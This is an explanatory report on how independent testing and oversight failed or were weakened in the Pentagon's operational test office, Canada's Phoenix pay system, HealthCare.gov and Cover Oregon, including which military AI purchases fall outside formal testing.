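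*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cited unnamed sources who said that the office's plan to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile defence system had partly triggered the cuts. Hegseth's order does not mention Golden Dome, and anonymous sources are not enough to establish that it was a motive. However, the department has done little to support its official explanation, and as of May 2026 it had not given Congress an analysis justifying the reorganisation, according to Senator Warren's office.

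The size of the cut depends on what is counted. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the authorised civilian posts, and the totals here are sums of its rows:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
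| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press reports often start from 94 instead. That figure, from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), counts the people then working in the office, 82 of them civilians, whereas GAO's table counts authorised civilian posts, filled or vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported a third figure, 126 civilian positions before the cuts, 106 of them filled. The larger number may include civilians on loan from the services, whom Hegseth sent back, or staff in directorates that he abolished. His order therefore cut the office by about half, two-thirds or three-quarters, depending on the starting figure.

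These figures exclude contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine put their number at 100 to 200, many of them from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre. Contractors held much of the office's technical knowledge, so a count of civil servants understates what the office lost.

### Fewer weapons on the list

The office keeps an oversight list of the programmes it chooses to watch. GAO counted 237 programmes on the list in the 2021 fiscal year, 243 in 2022, 266 in 2023, 265 in 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO's yearly figures show that 173 is the number after the cuts, although Breaking Defense took it as the number before them.

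The drop had other causes besides the loss of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported GAO's finding that some programmes had finished testing, some had been cancelled and others had merged. The office removed others because it judged that they no longer needed oversight. This last group is worrying because the programmes were still active and the office had just lost most of its staff. The Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which the Army is still developing, was among the programmes that came off the list.

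The timing also angered members of Congress. On 5 August 2025 the department told Senator Warren that the list had 251 programmes. Two days later, according to a follow-up letter from her office, the test office's website showed a list dated 31 July with 94 fewer programmes. She suspected that the department had deliberately misinformed Congress, though the official who wrote the reply may have had an old list.

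The remaining staff had more to do even with a shorter list. Before the cuts, the four warfare areas had 62 civilian posts for about 265 programmes, or roughly four programmes per post. In June 2025 they had 17 posts for about 250 programmes, or nearly 15 per post. By January 2026 the ratio had fallen to about six. These ratios are rough because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military personnel.

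### What GAO found after the cuts

GAO interviewed the office's action officers, the staff who follow individual programmes, who said they had been assigned more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Military Times reported that electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. The officers thought the new assignments made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing, but also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

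Some of the damage came from the speed of the cuts. IDA managed the department's raw test data, so when its contract stopped, the office's access to the data was disrupted for about two months. During that time, the director's legal right to see every record was of little use. The office also lost secure workspace that staff needed for classified programmes. Its senior deputy directors, who had ranked roughly level with two-star generals, left too, and mid-level staff took on their duties on top of their own. An action officer who has to tell a general that a test was inadequate now has less support.

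The action officers also worried that the services could avoid operational and live fire tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototyping and fielding weapons that skips many of the usual steps. GAO did not report a case in which a service had done so. But the incentive is obvious, and the hold point before full-rate production applies only to major programmes. Hegseth announced in November 2025 that speed was now the department's organising principle, which makes the faster route even more attractive. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to oversee more middle-tier efforts, but in February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110.

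GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a defect because of the cuts. That is unsurprising after only a year, since programmes take many years and the harm would be problems that nobody recorded.

Congress has partly pushed back. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the defence act of December 2025 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and to provide enough for research centres such as IDA to assist. The act also gave the director a new duty to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the defence acquisition system. A director could read this as an instruction to test early, but a Secretary could equally cite it against a test that delays a purchase.

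Congress also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

### The annual reports leave the public website

The office lost staff, and its reports became harder for the public to read. Every year the director must send Congress a summary of the department's operational testing, including any waivers of test requirements and the concerns they raised. If this report is classified or otherwise restricted, the director must also supply an unrestricted version. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed all of its annual reports from its public website, and readers needed a military identity card to reach them. According to Defense News, an official said adversaries could use AI to assemble a detailed picture of US weaknesses from the reports.

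The concern is reasonable, since AI models are very good at combining scattered facts. But the reports had been public for years, and foreign intelligence services have surely kept copies. POGO found that the files were still on the same website on 17 August and only the links were missing, and it published its own copies. The law on the director requires an unrestricted version for Congress and does not mention a website, although Senator Warren's office argues that Congress always intended the public to have it. The director's office cannot stop a purchase, so losing public readers seriously reduces its influence.

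### How the rules for testing AI weapons work

In December 2024 the test office issued manual 5000.101 on the operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It applies the office's usual focus on realistic missions and typical users to systems whose behaviour comes partly from trained models. The office can enforce it only on programmes it oversees. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, probably the part of the office best placed to keep the manual up to date.

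Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is stricter than the test office's statute in one respect, because it requires a favourable decision rather than only a report. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 version also requires verification, validation and realistic testing of such weapons, and new testing when changes to the system might alter its behaviour. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This excludes software that recommends targets for a person to approve, even if that person usually accepts the recommendation.

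The Chief Digital and AI Office, which the department created in 2022, publishes testing guides and tools for the rest of the department, but it also buys AI and promotes its use. In July 2025 it announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its staff may test these companies' models competently, but that is not IV&V, because the same office is responsible for delivery. DOT&E's *Publications* lists a 2023 workshop on testing AI that the two offices held with three other parts of the department. The number of hosts suggests that no single office is in charge of testing military AI.

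Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the newest commercial models to be available in the department within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for an independent operational test, especially of a model that many units will use for different purposes. The strategy also treats testing and certification as possible barriers to adoption and provides for waiving requirements that are not in statute. The director's powers are in Title 10 and so cannot be waived this way, but the AI manual and Directive 3000.09 are only departmental policy and could be.

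Congress has started to write its own rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the December 2025 act requires the Secretary to create a team to assess and oversee AI models. The team must write a department-wide framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. Another section requires a security policy covering the poisoning of training data and jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's restrictions. A third stops the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests unless he first gives Congress a certification. The framework is the most relevant of these to commercial models, but the team writing it will answer to the Secretary. A common testing procedure also does not by itself create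 an independent evaluator or a report to Congress.

More provisions are pending in the bill for the 2027 fiscal year. The committee version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for the test office and a repository for test data, both of which GAO had raised with lawmakers. It would also require doctrine on the use of autonomous systems. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

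### Which AI purchases the office does not test

Two definitions in the statute set most of the limits. An operational test is a field test of weapons, equipment or munitions to find out whether they are effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". A major programme is either one that meets a separate legal definition, which depends largely on cost, or one that the director designates. The director has a general duty to monitor all operational testing in the department, but the strongest powers, to approve the test plan and hold up full-rate production, apply to major programmes. On this reading, several kinds of AI purchase normally escape them:

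- Commercial chatbots for office work, such as drafting and summarising, are not combat equipment. The contracts are also usually far too small to count as major programmes, and a subscription to a hosted service has no production run for the law to hold up.
- AI in systems for pay, recruitment or benefits is outside for the same reason, however much harm a wrong decision might do to a soldier's family.
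- Cheap drones and other small autonomous weapons are meant for combat but may cost too little to qualify unless the director designates them.
- Middle-tier efforts and highly classified programmes are not automatically covered. GAO asked lawmakers to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee them.

The director could designate some of these programmes, but an office with 45 civilian posts has good reason not to add many. The hard cases will be general-purpose products that move from office work into operations. If a headquarters starts using a chatbot to compare plans of attack, the chatbot has arguably become equipment for use in combat, but there is no new purchase to prompt a test.

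Even if the director took on such a case, the director's right of access covers only records and data in the Department of Defense. For a hosted model, the director could demand the department's contract, logs and test results, but would have only black-box access to the model unless the contract gave the department more.

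## Why did the readiness reviews not stop Canada's Phoenix pay system?

Two outside firms reviewed Canada's Phoenix pay system in early 2016. One said that it was ready. The other warned that it might not pay people correctly, but the executives in charge of the project did not consider this warning before launch or mention it to the head of their department. Neither firm had a right comparable to that of the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who can by law put findings before the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Phoenix went live on 24 February 2016 and failed to pay tens of thousands of federal employees correctly and on time.

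### A $274 million system on a $155 million budget

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible, planned two changes at once. IBM would customise PeopleSoft, a commercial payroll product, for the whole government, and a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, would take over the payroll work of 46 departments and agencies. The government expected to save about $70 million a year, largely by replacing about 1,200 pay advisors with 550 staff in Miramichi.

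In spring 2012, IBM told the department that the software would cost C$274 million, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that approves spending, had allowed C$155 million. The department did not consider asking for more money. The three executives responsible for Phoenix worked with IBM to shrink the project to fit the budget. They removed or deferred more than 100 pay functions, decided not to test some others, assigned fewer staff, and cut the time between the two launch dates from seven months to two.

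Phoenix lacked important functions, such as processing retroactive pay and automatically calculating the raise due to someone temporarily filling a more senior job. The executives planned to add them only after all 101 departments and agencies had moved to Phoenix. They also left the forecast savings unchanged, although those savings depended on the software doing work that pay advisors had done by hand.

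### What the tests had already shown

The department had listed 984 functions that pay advisors would need at launch. The auditors later sampled 111 of them and found that 30 were not in the system. Of the other 81, 20 percent had failed the department's tests, and nobody had tested them again. About four in ten of the sampled functions were missing or had failed their last test.

The department also never tested Phoenix as a whole. It asked only six departments and agencies to take part in the final tests by pay advisors, and did not finish those tests. Four of the six told the auditors that the criteria for passing were unclear and results were recorded inconsistently.

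The closest thing to an operational test would have been a pilot in one department while the old system kept issuing everyone's pay. The executives cancelled it in June 2015 because critical functions had major defects, the system was unstable, and they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. Defects serious enough to prevent a trial in one department were the clearest warning against a wider launch, but 34 departments went live in the first wave eight months later.

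The pay centre in Miramichi was also overloaded. By July 2015 the department knew that each pay advisor there could handle about 150 employees' files, although it had planned for 200 before Phoenix and 400 afterwards. The centre already had 92,000 files, about 23,000 more than it could manage, and the executives still sent it another 92,000.

Gavin Liddy, the department's associate deputy minister, defended the decision to a parliamentary committee in November 2016. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #62 for Government Operations and Estimates*, he said the department had run 16,000 tests and launched with 124 known defects, none of them critical, whereas the old system had more than 1,000. The old system was failing, so delay was also risky. But a defect count leaves out functions that the executives had already removed, and thousands of separate tests cannot replace a test of the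 complete system.

Liddy also said that the first three pay cycles went well and that the serious problems emerged in May and June, when the pay centre fell behind. He was probably partly right. If so, even a perfect test of the software would have missed some of the problem. The evaluators would have had to test it together with the staff and the incoming data.

### Two reviews with different clients

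The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which gives departments guidance on projects, recommended independent reviews at key decision points, including launch. For Phoenix, the department hired S.i. Systems, which finished its report on 27 January 2016. The guidance called for such a review to follow the end of development, but testing and user training were still under way.

The project's executives had authority over S.i. Systems, the external firm that reviewed Phoenix's readiness. They helped write the interview questions and approved the list of people to interview, all of whom worked on the project. The firm still recorded significant concerns about security risks, future software upgrades, and the lack of detailed and tested contingency plans, but it concluded that Phoenix should launch in two waves, as scheduled. The firm lacked technical independence because the executives influenced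 what it examined, and managerial independence because they controlled its work.

The other review began in December 2015, when complaints from departments led the Secretariat to hire the consulting company Gartner. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the Phoenix executives were invited to take part but did not until late January. Gartner delivered its final report on 11 February, 13 days before launch. The one critical risk it identified was that Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time, because testing was incomplete and known defects might remain.

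Gartner recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was relatively simple and running the old system in parallel. This was good advice, because comparing each new payment with the old system's figure could have exposed errors that nobody had thought to test for.

Liddy objected that Gartner had relied on interviews with departments whose staff did not know what the project had done. When a member of parliament read out Gartner's statement that departmental testing had a pass rate of about 50 percent, Liddy called it incorrect. His criticism of the method was reasonable, but S.i. Systems's review was also one-sided because it interviewed only project staff. A better review would have interviewed both groups and checked their answers against the test records. The auditors later examined the records and confirmed Gartner's main point that testing was incomplete.

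### What reached the Deputy Minister

The Deputy Minister, the department's most senior civil servant, was responsible for making sure that someone oversaw the project. The auditors counted 11 Phoenix committees. Phoenix executives, or people who reported to them, chaired ten, and the executives also conveyed the advice of the eleventh. The department's internal auditors could have reported to the Deputy Minister directly, but they completed none of the four Phoenix audits they had planned.

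In January 2016, fourteen departments and agencies told Public Services and Procurement Canada that they had significant concerns about training, the pay centre and unsuccessful tests. On 29 January, its representatives assured a meeting of more than 30 deputy and associate deputy ministers that the department had resolved these problems or had procedures to deal with them. They acknowledged more than 100 defects but said manual solutions were in place. The meeting was an advisory forum with no authority over Phoenix, so the people who would have to pay their staff through the system could not formally challenge these assurances.

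On 18 February the Phoenix executives told the Deputy Minister that everything was ready. Their briefing documents mentioned none of the significant problems they knew about, and they did not tell him about the risks Gartner had identified. Michael Ferguson, then the Auditor General, told the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance (2018) that the executives had known about the individual problems but had not put them together to see how serious the situation was. This may explain the poor briefing, but the Deputy Minister could have put the risks together himself if the executives had listed them.

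Gartner's warning reached the associate deputy minister, one rank below the Deputy Minister. Marie Lemay, who took over as Deputy Minister after the first launch, said in testimony published by openparliament.ca that the government's comptroller general had also communicated the report to the associate deputy minister. Liddy confirmed that he had received a draft on 29 January. He said the department did not pass it to the minister, the politician at its head, because it believed it had dealt with the issues. The report seems not to have reached the Deputy Minister either, since the auditors found that he had no independent advice and relied solely on the Phoenix executives.

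It is also unclear whether the decision to launch Phoenix was the Deputy Minister's. The project's formal documents made the Phoenix executives responsible for it, and nobody recorded the decision. In effect, the people running the project also decided whether to launch it. Gartner's warning reached them, but they had no duty to act on it.

### Independent judgement and power over the decision

Gartner was independent of the project and reached the better conclusion, but its review did not affect the launch. S.i. Systems was much less independent, yet Liddy said the department had relied on its advice when deciding to go ahead. The executives may have used that advice only to confirm a choice they had already made, but it still let them tell anyone who asked that outsiders had checked the system.

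If S.i. Systems had been more independent, it would probably have written a less favourable report. That alone would not have stopped the launch, since the same executives would have received the report and could have set it aside as they did Gartner's. Giving S.i. Systems a veto without more independence would not have stopped the launch either, because the firm had approved it.

A guaranteed hearing before the Deputy Minister would have put Gartner's findings in front of someone less committed to the schedule. The auditors thought better information could have led to a different decision, but by then a delay would have been expensive. Beth Bell of IBM testified that Phoenix executives told her they had to launch fully by April 2016 because the pay advisors had already received their notices, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts. A parallel run would have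 needed some of those advisors, so the Deputy Minister would have had to find staff and money at short notice. A warning about the cancelled pilot in June 2015 would have given him eight months.

### Ten years of pay errors

Phoenix got worse after its launch. About 30 percent of employees had an error in the pay issued on 6 April 2016, and about 51 percent had one a year later. By June 2017, outstanding errors totalled more than $520 million in overpayments and underpayments, and almost 495,000 pay requests were waiting to be processed.

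The errors have continued. In 2024–25, 29 percent of employees had a mistake in their basic or acting pay, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). In September 2025 the pay centre had a backlog of more than 233,000 transactions, affecting more than 133,000 employees.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's own figure looks far better. Its briefing for a May 2026 hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), put pay accuracy at 98.4 percent at the end of 2025. The two figures may be compatible. If 98.4 percent is the share of payments that are correct, and errors fall at random, about a third of employees paid every two weeks would have at least one error in a year. Anyone setting an accuracy target for a payroll system should therefore specify whether it counts payments or people.

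### The promise of mandatory reviews

In 2018, the Auditor General recommended that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat carry out mandatory independent reviews of the key decisions in every government-wide technology project and report the conclusions to the responsible deputy minister. The Secretariat agreed, and Peter Wallace, its most senior official, promised the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts (2018) that it would also communicate any required corrective action and follow up. The department separately agreed to have its internal auditors report to the Deputy Minister on such projects.

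These reforms address two of the failures, because the project office would no longer choose the reviewer or control what the Deputy Minister hears. The committee was only "somewhat satisfied" and asked the Secretariat for the clearest possible definition of an independent review. It was right to insist, since the department had also described the S.i. Systems review as independent. The recommendation also did not require an unfavourable review to delay a launch, so a deputy minister could read a warning like Gartner's and still go ahead, although it would be harder to claim ignorance afterwards.

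### How Canada is testing the replacement

In May 2025 the government confirmed that Dayforce, a commercial product, would replace Phoenix and more than 30 human resources systems. Government-wide testing was due to begin in summer 2026. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission is to adopt Dayforce first, followed by the department and Shared Services Canada, the government's technology agency, all in 2027–28.

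The plan restores much of what the Phoenix executives cut. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Lessons Learned and Applied to HR and Pay Transformation* (2026) describes complete tests with users, a pilot in those three organisations, and a comparison of pay over several pay periods before launch. The checklist for going live will include the accuracy of that comparison. The department is designing a way to return to the old systems if the new one fails, and has promised several points at which the project must show it is ready before continuing.

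Senior officials from across government now oversee the work, but the department describes their groups as advisory, and the project's sponsor is one of the department's associate deputy ministers. The department has also arranged a contract for outside assessments. Those assessments could repeat the S.i. Systems arrangement unless someone outside the project sets the questions and receives the answers directly.

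Internal auditors have at least examined this project, which they did not do for Phoenix. For Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Health Check on the Human Resources and Pay Feasibility Project* (2026), they reviewed 17 parts of the feasibility study that preceded the choice of Dayforce. They found the reported quality results accurate for eight parts, partly accurate for six and impossible to assess for three. Some of the evidence had not been kept. The study's rules allowed work to continue even after an overall rating of "insufficient" if there was a validated plan to fix the problems within a reasonable time. That exception is sensible in a feasibility study, but in a launch checklist it could allow the kind of workarounds that the executives offered for Phoenix.

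In January 2026 the department moved the date for finishing the transition from 2034 to March 2031, partly to avoid the cost of running two pay systems for so long. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found the project on course to deliver accurate pay, but its audit did not examine testing. The office also warned that the shorter schedule could leave less time to test and stabilise Dayforce.

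The preliminary cost estimate is $4.2 billion, which excludes what departments will spend on the move. Global News reported that Karen Hogan, the current Auditor General, called the estimate "rough" and expects the real cost to be higher. Detailed estimates are due by December 2026. If they exceed what the Treasury Board will pay, the department will have to choose, as it did in 2012, between cutting the work and asking for more time or money. It has said that this time it could ask for more.

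## Why did repeated written warnings not delay HealthCare.gov?

The managers of HealthCare.gov received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013, according to *HealthCare.gov* (2016), a case study by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. They launched the website on 1 October 2013 as planned, and only six people managed to apply and choose a health plan that day. Some of the warnings had reached the head of the agency, whereas Gartner's warning about Phoenix apparently never reached that level. Even so, the agency held no formal discussion of delaying HealthCare.gov.

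HealthCare.gov is the federal website where people buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Each state could build its own online insurance marketplace, called an exchange, or leave the job to the federal government. At first, 36 states used the federal site. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), ran the project from January 2011. Its main contractor, CGI Federal, built the core of the system, and another company, QSSI, built the part that created accounts and checked users' identities.

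The inspector general's staff interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors, and searched about 2.5 million documents. The interviewees already knew how the launch had gone, so the emails and reports written before it are better evidence than their memories.

### Who read the warnings

CMS had hired a technical advisor, who wrote six reports between June and October 2012 for the agency's administrator and the leaders of its exchange policy office. An outside firm, TurningPoint Global Solutions, wrote another 11 reports during 2012 and 2013, but these went only to technical staff. In February 2013 the firm found many defects in CGI Federal's code, and in April it listed the ten greatest risks, including poor planning for the site's capacity.

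Early in 2013 the HHS secretary also hired the consulting firm McKinsey to review how CMS was managing the project. McKinsey's advice went only to senior officials such as the administrator. The deputy chief information officer, the chief technician on the build, said that technical staff did not know about it. Senior officials therefore heard that management was weak but did not see TurningPoint's evidence of how this was affecting the code. Poor distribution of the warnings cannot fully explain why the launch went ahead, though, because the technical advisor had already described the problems to the administrator in detail.

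Less formal warnings also failed to reach the right people. Technical staff avoided reporting bad news, partly because they expected to succeed in the end and partly because they had no time to answer executives' questions. HHS's technology leaders asked CMS for more information in the summer of 2013 but did not get it. CGI Federal had told CMS staff in weekly reports since February 2012 that late decisions were delaying its work. Its managers later said they should have gone directly to the administrator instead of keeping to the usual chain of command.

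### What the managers did about them

By January 2013, the most common advice to CMS's leaders was to put one person in charge and stop changing the policy. The White House's chief information officer had recommended a single chief executive for the project in late 2011. CMS finally gave the role to its chief operating officer in early 2013, but did not formally announce the appointment, define the responsibilities or remove any of the officer's other work. One staff member said "the group sort of knew". When the inspector general's team asked which division had led the project, staff named four. CMS had nominally followed the recommendation, and nobody outside the project was checking whether anything had changed.

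CMS reacted more strongly to a failed delivery than to the written warnings. It had asked CGI Federal to deliver a fairly simple feature by 1 July 2013 that would let people create accounts before enrolment opened. A week after that date, CMS staff found 105 defects in it. An official in the policy office called this "our first inkling into how bad things were", although most of the written warnings, including TurningPoint's list of risks, had come earlier. CMS then added 60 of its staff to the 51 already working on the project.

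### The last weeks before launch

In August the managers cut the website down to the functions they considered essential: taking applications, deciding eligibility and letting people select a plan. They postponed the Spanish-language site, the site for small businesses and a tool for browsing plans. When CMS's leaders asked for a live demonstration about a month before launch, CGI Federal showed them still images of the software. It later gave two successful live demonstrations, but a developer's demonstration is weak evidence of how a system will cope with many real users.

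CMS never completed an end-to-end test, in which testers take an application through every part of the system, because the parts arrived too late. Its technical team considered launching on time more important than finding and fixing performance problems. One official described the launch as a test, after which CMS would make repairs, as it had with the Medicare prescription drug programme in 2006.

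On 24 September, CMS's chief information security officer objected that the core system did not reasonably meet the agency's security requirements, citing a lack of security testing. CMS still had to authorise the system before launch, which was normally the chief information officer's job, but he, the administrator and the chief operating officer decided that someone more senior should sign this authorisation. On 27 September the administrator signed a six-month interim authorisation, on condition that CMS completed the tests and monitored the system continuously.

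This was in effect a waiver with a deadline. CMS did more security testing in December, and the chief information officer signed a full authorisation in March 2014. The procedure brought a serious objection to the top of the agency within three days, and a named official accepted the risk in writing. However, the deciding official also wanted the launch to go ahead, and she was free to postpone a test that should have been done before it.

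In a limited performance test on 26 September, CMS also discovered that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned. Officials drove to the company that supplied the computing capacity and asked it to double all of it within 72 hours. The company did so, and just before launch a CMS official reported that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

On 1 October about 250,000 people were on the site at once, five times the number CMS had expected, and outages began within two hours. The first bottleneck was QSSI's account system. QSSI said it had not known that every visitor would need an account, because it had expected many to use the browsing tool without one. CMS had postponed that tool, which would have required an account anyway. As with Starliner's clock, the misunderstanding was about how two companies' work fit together. A full test with realistic numbers of users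 would probably have exposed it.

The bottleneck also hid worse faults in the core system. In some cases the software queried the database more than 100 times for an operation that needed one or two queries, which doubling the hardware could not fix.

### Why nobody proposed waiting

Some CMS staff and contractors wrongly believed that the law required the website to open on 1 October. The Affordable Care Act required coverage to begin by 1 January 2014 and had the HHS secretary set the enrolment period. A formal discussion of delay would presumably have exposed this mistake.

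People who knew the law had other reasons to keep quiet. Some at HHS and CMS feared that a late launch would help the members of Congress who were trying to repeal the act. Because the White House had publicly committed to the date, CGI Federal did not ask for more time. Several key technical staff never discussed the date with CMS's leaders. Others may have assumed that someone would call off the launch at the last minute if the site did not work, since the website for the Medicare drug programme had opened three weeks late.

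A long delay might not have been better. CMS and its contractors had the site working for large numbers of people by 1 December, and 5.4 million people had selected a plan by the end of the first enrolment period. Waiting until December would have left one month before coverage had to begin, and the repairs might have taken longer without the pressure of a public failure. A gradual opening would have been a better compromise. An HHS official later called it "a crazy idea" to launch to the whole country on the first day.

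### Oregon's two years of red ratings

Oregon chose to build its own exchange, Cover Oregon, and hired the consulting firm Maximus to review the work. The state called this quality assurance, but Maximus was a separate company doing a job close to IV&V. Its analysts interviewed dozens of staff, attended regular meetings and wrote thousands of pages, according to KATU's *Audit reports chronicle Cover Oregon's failure* (2014).

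First Data's *Cover Oregon Website Implementation Assessment* (2014) describes what happened to those pages. The firm did the assessment for the state's governor and interviewed 67 people. The governor's office set the questions, so the assessment's account of what that office knew deserves some caution. Oracle, which supplied the software and many of the people who customised it, did not let its project staff take part.

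Maximus first warned in November 2011 that the state would carry more of the risk itself because it had decided not to hire a systems integrator, a company responsible for making all the parts work together. By August 2012, Maximus rated every category in its monthly status report red, meaning high risk. In September 2013 it found that more features were breaking than were being repaired, and advised Cover Oregon to withhold payment from Oracle until government lawyers had reviewed the contract.

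| Recipient | What it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon Health Authority, which built the exchange until May 2013 | Quarterly Maximus reports | Answered most findings, often not well enough for Maximus to close them |
| Cover Oregon's managers | Monthly Maximus reports | The same |
| Cover Oregon's board | Some of the Maximus reports | Relied mainly on the executive director for updates |
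| Legislative Fiscal Office | Regular Maximus reports | Repeatedly raised risks, but its analyst had several other projects to watch |
| Legislative Oversight Committee | No Maximus reports | Heard every month that the project was on track |
| Governor's office | A legislator's letter about one Maximus report | Heard from the project that the problems had been addressed |
| CMS, as federal funder | Status reports, some without Maximus's ratings | Cleared Oregon in September 2013 to continue towards launch |

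In September 2012, more than a year before the launch, Representative Richardson wrote to the governor, passing on Maximus's concerns and warning that the exchange could become the state's next multimillion-dollar technology fiasco. The warning got past the project's managers, but it had no effect because the governor's office had only the project's own account of whether anyone had fixed the problems.

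Officials who did read the reports had grown used to them. Interviewees told First Data that people saw the red ratings as normal for such a large project with such a tight schedule. After 15 months of red ratings for governance, readers could not tell from another one that things had got worse.

Oracle's progress figures would have been more useful. They showed the work 77 percent complete on 1 May 2013 and 88 percent complete on 21 August. At that pace, the developers would have finished in mid-December. By August they had worked more hours than they had estimated in May for the whole job, and the estimate had since grown by 21 percent. Cover Oregon's project team said it could see almost none of these figures. Rocky King, Cover Oregon's executive director, said he had trusted Oracle's assurances that the system would be ready. The state was mostly paying Oracle's consultants by the hour,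 so the company had little financial reason to be realistic about dates.

Oregon did at least consider a delay, which was one of three options King gave the board in July 2013. In August the board chose to open the site first to insurance agents and community groups. Twenty-two months of warnings from Maximus had not stopped the launch, but King stopped it after Cover Oregon's end-to-end test failed on 28 September.

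Stopping spared the public a broken website but left them without a working one for months. Cover Oregon had planned only for outages of a day or two, and the state had to hire staff to enrol people by hand. The board voted unanimously on 25 April 2014 to move to HealthCare.gov, according to a staff report by the House Oversight Committee Democrats, who blamed Oracle. Oracle blamed the state for changing its requirements and not hiring an integrator. Northwest News Network's *Independent Audit Outlines Problems At Cover Oregon* (2014) reported that the director of the Oregon Health Authority resigned after First Data's review.

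### The federal rule on reviewing state systems

A federal rule, 45 CFR 95.626, lets HHS require IV&V of certain state systems it helps pay for. HHS adopted the rule as part of a package that cut paperwork for lower-risk projects and increased oversight of higher-risk ones (Federal Register, 2010). The package covers systems for Medicaid, children's health insurance, child support, foster care and other child welfare services. It did not cover HealthCare.gov, which was a federal system.

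FindLaw reproduces the rule, which lists eight grounds for considering a review. A project qualifies if:

- it may miss a legal deadline for automation
- it may miss a critical milestone
- it needs to start again or be completely redesigned
- the state is developing it under certain waivers of the Social Security Act
- it is at risk of failure, major delay or cost overrun
- the state has submitted its planning documents late or incomplete
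- the state's purchasing policies put it at risk, for example by repeatedly avoiding competition
- the state has not adequately involved the offices that will use it.

Most of these grounds concern delivery. A system on time and within budget could meet none of the eight even if it was about to cut off benefits for thousands of eligible people. Several also apply only once trouble is visible, so a review may start well after the requirements stage.

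A project that meets one of the conditions does not automatically undergo IV&V. Under the rule, an assessment of whether it needs IV&V "may be required". CMS goes further in *Do Eligibility & Enrollment projects need to have Independent Validation and Verification* (2020), committing to an assessment whenever a state's eligibility or enrolment project meets any of the conditions. CMS then decides whether the project needs IV&V.

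Unless HHS grants an exception, the reviewer must be independent of the state as well as the software company. The state normally hires the reviewer, but HHS must approve the contract in advance, and the contract must name the key people doing the work. The reviewer examines the technical work and how the state and its vendor are managing the project, and consults future users. The reviewer must send the results to the state and, at the same time, directly to the federal agencies that required the review.

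This arrangement gives the reviewer considerable managerial independence, because no state official can soften or withhold a finding before the funder sees it. Financial independence is weaker, because the rule does not remove the reviewer's budget from state control. The rule also does not require the state to fix the problems the reviewer finds, or to postpone a launch until they are fixed. Its wording was unchanged in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that tracks federal regulations.

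### Would a copy to the funder have helped?

Reports directly from Maximus would have given CMS a more accurate picture of Oregon's project. In February 2013, Cover Oregon's internal status report rated the project's scope, schedule and quality red, while its report to CMS that month was mostly yellow and green. In April's report to CMS, the only red item for the exchange was a delay that Oregon attributed to CMS. Oregon had put its combined exchange and Medicaid project through the federal planning process that includes the rule, so CMS could probably have required a review under the rule. Maximus would then have had to send CMS its findings unedited.

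But CMS already had reason to worry. In June 2013 it criticised Oregon's contingency plans. On 30 August Oregon told CMS that it would move untested code into the live system, reasoning that most of the code had passed earlier tests. Less than two weeks later, CMS cleared Oregon to continue towards an October launch. CMS was a funder outside Oregon's project office, but it wanted the exchanges open on time as much as Oregon did, and it was failing to act on similar warnings about its own website.

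Under an equivalent rule, TurningPoint's reports on HealthCare.gov could have gone straight to HHS. This might have helped the department's technology leaders, who were asking CMS for information and not getting it. It would have made less difference to the CMS administrator, who already had plenty of warnings.

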